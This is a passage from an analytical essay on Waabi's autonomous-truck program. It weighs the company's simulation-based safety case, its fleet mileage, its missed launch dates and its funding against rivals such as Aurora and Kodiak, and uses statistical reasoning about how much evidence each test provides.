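However, they know this only because someone checked the log against the real scene. A list of detected objects is just as readable when it leaves out a stalled car, and in a driverless truck nobody is there to notice the omission. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) describes a fault monitor that tracks the health of the vehicle and the driving system. It should catch a dead sensor, but a driving system with no faults can still misperceive the scene with high confidence.

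A readable output may also have had little effect on the decision. If the planner receives only the list of objects, the list contains all the information it had about the traffic. But developers often let the planner use the network's internal features too, because a list discards useful detail. The planner's decision can then depend on information that isn't in the list, or be unaffected by objects the list includes.

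Work on systems from other companies and universities suggests that a network's readable outputs may not control its driving. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), by Ljungbergh and colleagues, put two end-to-end research planners into simulated near-crashes, such as a stationary vehicle in the lane ahead. Both had done well on recordings of ordinary driving but often crashed in the simulations. Collisions fell when the researchers added a step that moved the planned path away from objects the network itself had predicted, so in some cases the network had apparently detected the hazard and still planned a path into it. Those planners date from 2023 and learned from recorded drives, whereas Waabi trains its Driver in closed loop on scenarios chosen to make it fail. The result is poor evidence about the Waabi Driver, or about current systems generally, but it gives good reason to test whether readable outputs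 control the driving.

Waabi could run such a test by deleting a detected car from the Driver's intermediate output, without changing the sensor data, and checking whether the planned path changes as it should. Repeating this over many scenes would show how far engineers can trust the intermediate outputs as explanations of the planned path. Neither the self-assessment nor the current safety page mentions such a test.

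Simulation gives Urtasun a better answer to the worry about retraining than interpretability does. Suppose a new version of the Driver fails in one out of every 10,000 merges that the old version handled. Waabi would need to test about 30,000 varied merges to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeating those tests on the road for every version would be impractical, but a simulator can run them routinely. The method finds only failures that the simulator reproduces.

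"Verifiable" seems to mean that engineers can examine the Driver's decisions and test them in bulk. The results are useful evidence for a safety case, but much weaker than a proof that the truck will behave safely in every situation.

### How safe is safe enough

No law sets the level of safety a driverless truck must reach, so Waabi has chosen its own. In its self-assessment, Waabi says it strives to be at least as safe as "a licensed and unimpaired human driver" driving the same base vehicle under the same operating conditions.

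This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. It is also harder to verify statistically. Urtasun's figure of one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles covers all human driving. If excluding unlicensed and impaired drivers lowered that rate by a quarter, the distance needed to show by road testing alone that a system matches it would rise from 30 million miles to 40 million.

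Waabi uses a different test to decide whether to launch, the "absence of unreasonable risk." It treats risk as a combination of an event's severity and how often the truck would be exposed to it. Every event within the scope of its safety case must be either tolerable or controllable, meaning that the truck can avoid a conflict by braking or steering. Bad weather, for example, can be tolerable if the company checks the forecast and the truck slows down or stops when conditions change. Waabi can also reduce the risk by limiting its operations, for instance by refusing hazardous cargo.

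The approach is sensible, but much depends on what Waabi considers tolerable. In its self-assessment, Waabi says it will set its acceptance targets according to the size of the operation it wants to approve, but it gives no numbers. The Waabi Safety Committee, an internal body, makes all safety decisions and gives the final approval. Waabi says experts will regularly assess the quality of its claims and evidence, but doesn't say whether any will come from outside the company.

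Waabi's safety page also cites 5,472 deaths a year in large-truck crashes in the United States and says human error was a critical factor in 87% of fatal truck crashes. These figures are a strong reason to want safer trucks soon, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular truck is safer, because an automated driver can avoid human errors and still make errors of its own.

### The evidence available to regulators and the public

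Urtasun accepts that developers should give people evidence of safety. She told Tech Brew that proving a highway truck safe takes "something more than just to say, 'I use simulation,'" and she has offered to let regulators use Waabi's simulator, which the law does not require.

NHTSA is working on some of the tools it would need to take up such an offer. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said it was studying simulation as a "complementary tool" for assessing automated vehicles, which is close to Urtasun's more careful statements about its role. The agency is also developing tests that mix virtual and physical objects, much as Waabi does on its track. It is also developing independent recorders that capture what happens around vehicles, including heavy ones. With a recorder on a Waabi truck, the agency could compare its own record of real drives with Waabi World.

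For now, outsiders have much less to work with. Waabi has published its 2023 self-assessment, research papers, the formula and headline figure for its realism score, and general accounts of its testing. Waabi cautions in the self-assessment that it is "not intended to prove the credibility for a particular sign-off." It also promised follow-up publications on the simulator, how it evaluates the Driver's behavior at scale, and how it verifies the vehicle platform.

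Waabi has since run trucks with nobody on board, but only on a closed track in Phoenix, starting in October 2025. In a December 2025 post, Waabi says these runs followed "a rigorous safety assessment" of the Driver's entire design, implementation and operation. The post describes the backup systems Waabi built, but not the assessment's criteria, its results or who carried it out. Waabi also doesn't appear to have published a full safety case, the failure rates its Driver must stay below, or the rates it has achieved in simulation. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare Waabi's safety case with the rivals' cases that Urtasun has criticized.

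## Whether a small fleet and a late launch count against the strategy

Outsiders have no full safety case to read, so they have judged Waabi mostly by its number of trucks, miles driven and missed launch dates. By those measures it is behind Aurora. But Urtasun's strategy calls for a small fleet, and she says the software is ready and Waabi is waiting for truck hardware.

### Trucks and miles

Waabi Logistics, the company's trucking arm, had 12 trucks and 13 drivers in August 2026 and reported driving 121,580 miles in 2024. These figures come from Platform Aeronaut's *Waabi Logistics*, a tracker that copies federal carrier records. It lists no reportable crashes in the two years to August 2026. It also lists five inspections, none of which put a truck or driver out of service.

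The mileage covers all of the carrier's driving, including any miles driven manually, but it may leave out partners' trucks. Waabi's newest freight runs, for instance, use Volvo's freight service, so another carrier may report those miles. If the fleet was the same size in 2024, each truck averaged about 10,000 miles, a tenth of what Urtasun assumes a truck can cover in a year, so Waabi was evidently not trying to accumulate miles.

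Aurora has driven farther, with 440,000 miles on ten driverless routes by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Kodiak, another competitor, had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab at the end of that month, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). They work in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, where Paxton says they haul fracking sand in constrained environments, which is easier than driving on an interstate.

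None of these companies has driven close to the 30 million miles it would need to prove its safety from road driving alone. Aurora's total is about 1.5% of that distance. Kodiak's 35 trucks would take more than eight years to cover it, even at 100,000 miles each per year, and Waabi would take almost 250 years at its 2024 pace. This supports Urtasun's argument, because Aurora and Kodiak must also have relied on something besides road miles when they removed the drivers from their trucks.

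A clean record over such distances is weak evidence too. By Urtasun's benchmark, a truck ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have a life-threatening accident once every million miles. It would still have an 89% chance of driving 121,580 miles without one, and a 64% chance of driving 440,000.

Road miles are more useful for discovering hazards that nobody thought to simulate. If one such hazard turns up every million miles on average, a fleet has an 11% chance of meeting it at least once in 121,580 miles and a 36% chance in 440,000, so Aurora has a real advantage in finding these hazards.

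That advantage will probably grow. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to be building 1,000 trucks a year by then. Two hundred trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would cover 30 million miles in 18 months. Aurora could then start to produce the road evidence that Urtasun considers impractical to gather, though only after its launch.

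### The launch record

In June 2024, Urtasun said Waabi's trucks were on the verge of Level 4 autonomy, which Fortune (2024) defined as driving without any human intervention. In February 2025, she said Waabi would launch its first operations with no safety driver on board by the end of that year, according to Transport Topics' *Volvo, Waabi Partner to Produce Autonomous Trucks*. "I call 2025 the year of AV trucking," she said.

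By the end of October 2025, Waabi had narrowed its goal. In BetaKit's *Waabi’s self-driving system now powers Volvo’s new autonomous truck*, Urtasun said the company was "tracking toward driverless software readiness by the end of this year." She added that Waabi would keep an observer in the cab until "the fully redundant hardware platform is ready," meaning a truck with backup steering, braking, power and computing, so that one failure does not disable it.

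Waabi had built the backup systems into a few trucks itself for that month's runs with an empty cab on the Phoenix track. It said in December 2025 that truck makers' own redundant platforms had not yet received all the approvals and validation they needed for driverless use.

The launch date moved again in 2026. In May, CNBC reported that Waabi expected driverless trucks to be carrying freight across the Southwest by the end of the year. In September, according to BetaKit's Alex Riehl, Ron said the system was ready "today" and that Volvo would finish its validation by the end of the year, allowing a launch in Texas by early 2027. That is a little over a year later than the date Urtasun gave in February 2025.

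Her explanation for the delay is plausible, because simulation can improve a truck's software but can't add backup hardware such as a second steering motor. Waabi seems to have acted on this reasoning, since in October 2025 it had trucks with its own backup systems but ran them with empty cabs only on the track.

The explanation doesn't excuse the original forecast, though. When Urtasun promised driverless operations by the end of 2025, Waabi and Volvo engineers had already worked together for two years, so she was in a good position to know how much work the truck still needed. The missed date is a reason to discount her next forecast, but it is weak evidence about whether simulation works.

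The delay does mean the strategy has not yet had its most important test. Waabi has not begun driverless service on public roads with a safety case based mostly on simulation, so nobody can compare the failures the company predicts with what happens in service.

### Whether Waabi is behind

When the New York Times asked about Aurora being first to go driverless in Texas, Urtasun replied, "We are not behind on this path. We'll see who launches first," according to CNBC. Aurora had already launched, in the ordinary sense of the word. Her better argument is that some of the launches came too early.

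At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in 2026, Urtasun said some competitors were running driverless vehicles on public roads without full validation and called this dangerous, according to a summary in CEOInterviews.AI's *Raquel Urtasun*, a collection of her talks. In a quotation from the same collection, she attributes such deployments to pressure to show investors progress or to a shortage of money.

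Aurora's experience gives Urtasun some support. It started its commercial driverless service in 2025 and added an observer to the cab several weeks later, according to BusinessGhana's *Waabi unveils autonomous truck made in partnership with Volvo* (2025). Aurora said the truck maker Paccar had asked for the observer because its truck contained prototype parts, and maintained that the observer was not necessary for safety. Paccar's request suggests that at least one manufacturer thought its truck was not ready for an empty driver's seat, which is close to Urtasun's complaint, but it isn't evidence of a fault in Aurora's driving software.

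Aurora has since put its second-generation hardware into service on trucks from another maker, International, according to CFi.CN. Waabi's hardware problem therefore comes partly from its decision to wait for Volvo. This may turn out well, since Volvo designed the truck for driverless use and plans to build it in its own Virginia factory, but it also ties Waabi's launch to another company's schedule.

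Truck supply may also limit Waabi's growth. Urtasun told the Autonocast podcast that truck makers' production capacity, rather than technology or demand, would hold back early expansion. Volvo plans to go driverless on US highways in the first quarter of 2027 and to have more than 300 autonomous trucks in operation by the end of that year, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora is also a Volvo partner, so those trucks may not all use Waabi's system.

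Waabi is closer to Kodiak in long-haul trucking. In September 2026, Kodiak's trucks still carried a safety observer between Dallas and Houston. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), the company said the trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year.

Kodiak also publishes a readiness figure, the percentage of the claims and evidence in its long-haul safety case that it considers materially complete. The figure rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% at the end of August. At that pace it would reach 100% around the end of January 2027, about when Waabi hopes to launch, though the last few percent may well be the hardest to complete. Like Waabi's realism score, the figure is the company's assessment of its own work.

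### Who is in the cab

In late 2026, Waabi announced several freight operations that readers could easily mistake for the promised launch. On October 5, Volvo (2026) announced that it and Waabi had begun autonomous operations in Texas for Warp, a freight network and the partnership's first customer. The trucks run between Dallas and Houston with "an observer in the driver's seat," according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Waabi also signed Warrior Logistics that month, for freight on the same corridor.

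In December, Waabi's trucks delivered cement to a data center project in West Texas for the AI infrastructure company Crusoe. Cole (2026), in *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, writes that this "exceeds predictions" Ron had made in September about deployment in early 2027. But Ron meant deployment after Volvo's validation, and Cole doesn't say whether anyone is in the cab. Waabi has carried freight in Texas with people on board for nearly four years, so another customer is a commercial success but not an early driverless launch.

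Urtasun said in a late 2026 interview that Waabi's trucks still had a safety driver "there really to monitor the vehicle," so the Warrior and Crusoe trucks probably carry someone too. She and Volvo may be using "safety driver" and "observer" for the same person, but it matters whether the person in the driver's seat can take over. If so, a trip without a crash is evidence about the software and the person together. To judge the software alone, outsiders would at least need to know how often that person intervened.

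### Money and robotaxis

In January 2026 Waabi announced $1 billion in funding for robotaxis as well as trucks. On Autonocast's *#359*, the hosts asked whether that was enough for both, who would build the robotaxi, and what Waabi's claim of "extraordinary capital efficiency" was based on. Urtasun has said the money is enough to carry out her plans.

Urtasun told Transport Topics in February 2025 that using AI to prepare for rare situations had let Waabi "go much faster and be more capital efficient." Her claim of efficiency has some support. Waabi had raised $280 million in total by then, while Aurora lost almost that much, $270 million, in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But this comparison overstates Waabi's efficiency, because Aurora was already paying to run and expand a driverless service.

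Those costs are still ahead of Waabi. Aurora's operations used $225 million in cash that quarter, and at that rate $1 billion would last about 13 months. Waabi also can't yet count on all of its $1 billion, because $250 million of it is a commitment from Uber that depends on milestones the companies had not made public, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). To make the money last longer, Waabi would have to keep its spending well below Aurora's while developing a second product. Urtasun replies that trucks and robotaxis share one AI "brain." That should reduce software costs, but Waabi would still have to pay for vehicles and a separate robotaxi safety case.

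The robotaxi plan is also less definite than its headline number. Urtasun has described it as Uber's commitment to deploy more than 25,000 Waabi robotaxis "over the next couple of years." Axios reported instead that Waabi had agreed to deploy at least 25,000, exclusively on Uber's network. Axios could not establish which vehicles Waabi would use, or where and when it would deploy them, and said there was no vehicle purchase agreement yet. In a similar deal with the self-driving company Nuro and the carmaker Lucid, Uber had agreed to buy 20,000 cars over six years. Waabi's entire $1 billion comes to $40,000 per robotaxi, with nothing left for software or trucks, so someone else will almost certainly have to buy the cars.

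Uber has also created a division to collect real-world driving data for its self-driving partners, including Waabi. The data could be valuable because Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, builds its scenes from recorded drives. Waabi may need fewer miles from its own trucks, but the simulator still depends on someone recording drives on real roads.

### A new truck and an unfamiliar route

A small fleet would matter much less if the Waabi Driver could handle new trucks and new roads without new data. Waabi says it demonstrated both in 2026.

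In June, Waabi (2026) announced that it had moved the Driver from a Peterbilt 579 to the Volvo VNL Autonomous without new road data, simulated data or further training. The Volvo has different sensors, controls and physical characteristics. Waabi says the truck has driven on highways and city streets without human intervention "since the very first mile."

This would be an impressive result. A network trained with one camera position can misjudge distances when the camera moves, and a steering command that suits one truck may make another run wide in a curve. Waabi doesn't say how the Driver handled these differences, but simulation is a plausible explanation. If engineers train the Driver on many simulated sensor layouts and truck designs, a real new truck may differ from those no more than they differ from one another.

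Waabi's announcement, however, gives no mileage and doesn't compare the Driver's performance in the two trucks. Waabi also says the transfer required no engineering, but that can only be true of the driving model. Waabi and Volvo had been working together for two years before they announced their partnership, and they had integrated the Driver into the Volvo truck by October 2025.

Even if the Driver's skills transfer to a new truck, Waabi still needs safety evidence for that truck. Trucking Dive wrote that most systems need more engineering, testing and validation on each new truck, and that Waabi says its architecture "eliminates that step." The architecture may eliminate retraining, but three months later Ron was still waiting for Volvo to finish validating the truck.

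In Waabi's 300-mile test on new roads in September 2026, the truck finished without anyone intervening. This is good evidence that the Driver doesn't need frequent help on unfamiliar roads, since a system that needed help every 50 miles on average would have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of finishing without it. But a system that needed help every 300 miles would have had a 37% chance, and one that needed it every 1,000 miles a 74% chance, though neither would be fit to drive with an empty cab. To show with 95% confidence that the Driver needs help less than once every 10,000 miles on new roads, Waabi would have to complete 100 such trips without an intervention.

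A single success would also mean more if Waabi had announced the attempt and its route beforehand, because a company that tries several routes can publicize only the one that went well. Nothing suggests that Waabi selected its result this way. A trip without an intervention can still include mistakes, such as following too closely behind a car that happens not to brake.

The choice of road also matters. Waabi titled a post, apparently about this test, *Built to generalize. Proven on I-35*. An interstate that is new to the truck still has the same kinds of signs, lane markings and ramps as the one between Dallas and Houston. A mountain pass in snow would be a much harder test of whether the Driver can generalize.

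Even if Waabi's Driver handled every new road well, Waabi would still need data on each one, because Urtasun's plan for estimating risk requires the simulator's statistics to match the roads where the trucks will operate. Waabi can't learn from one trip how often drivers on a road fall asleep or enter the highway in the wrong direction. It could get some of those figures from public crash records, but for the rest it would need far more driving than 12 trucks can do.
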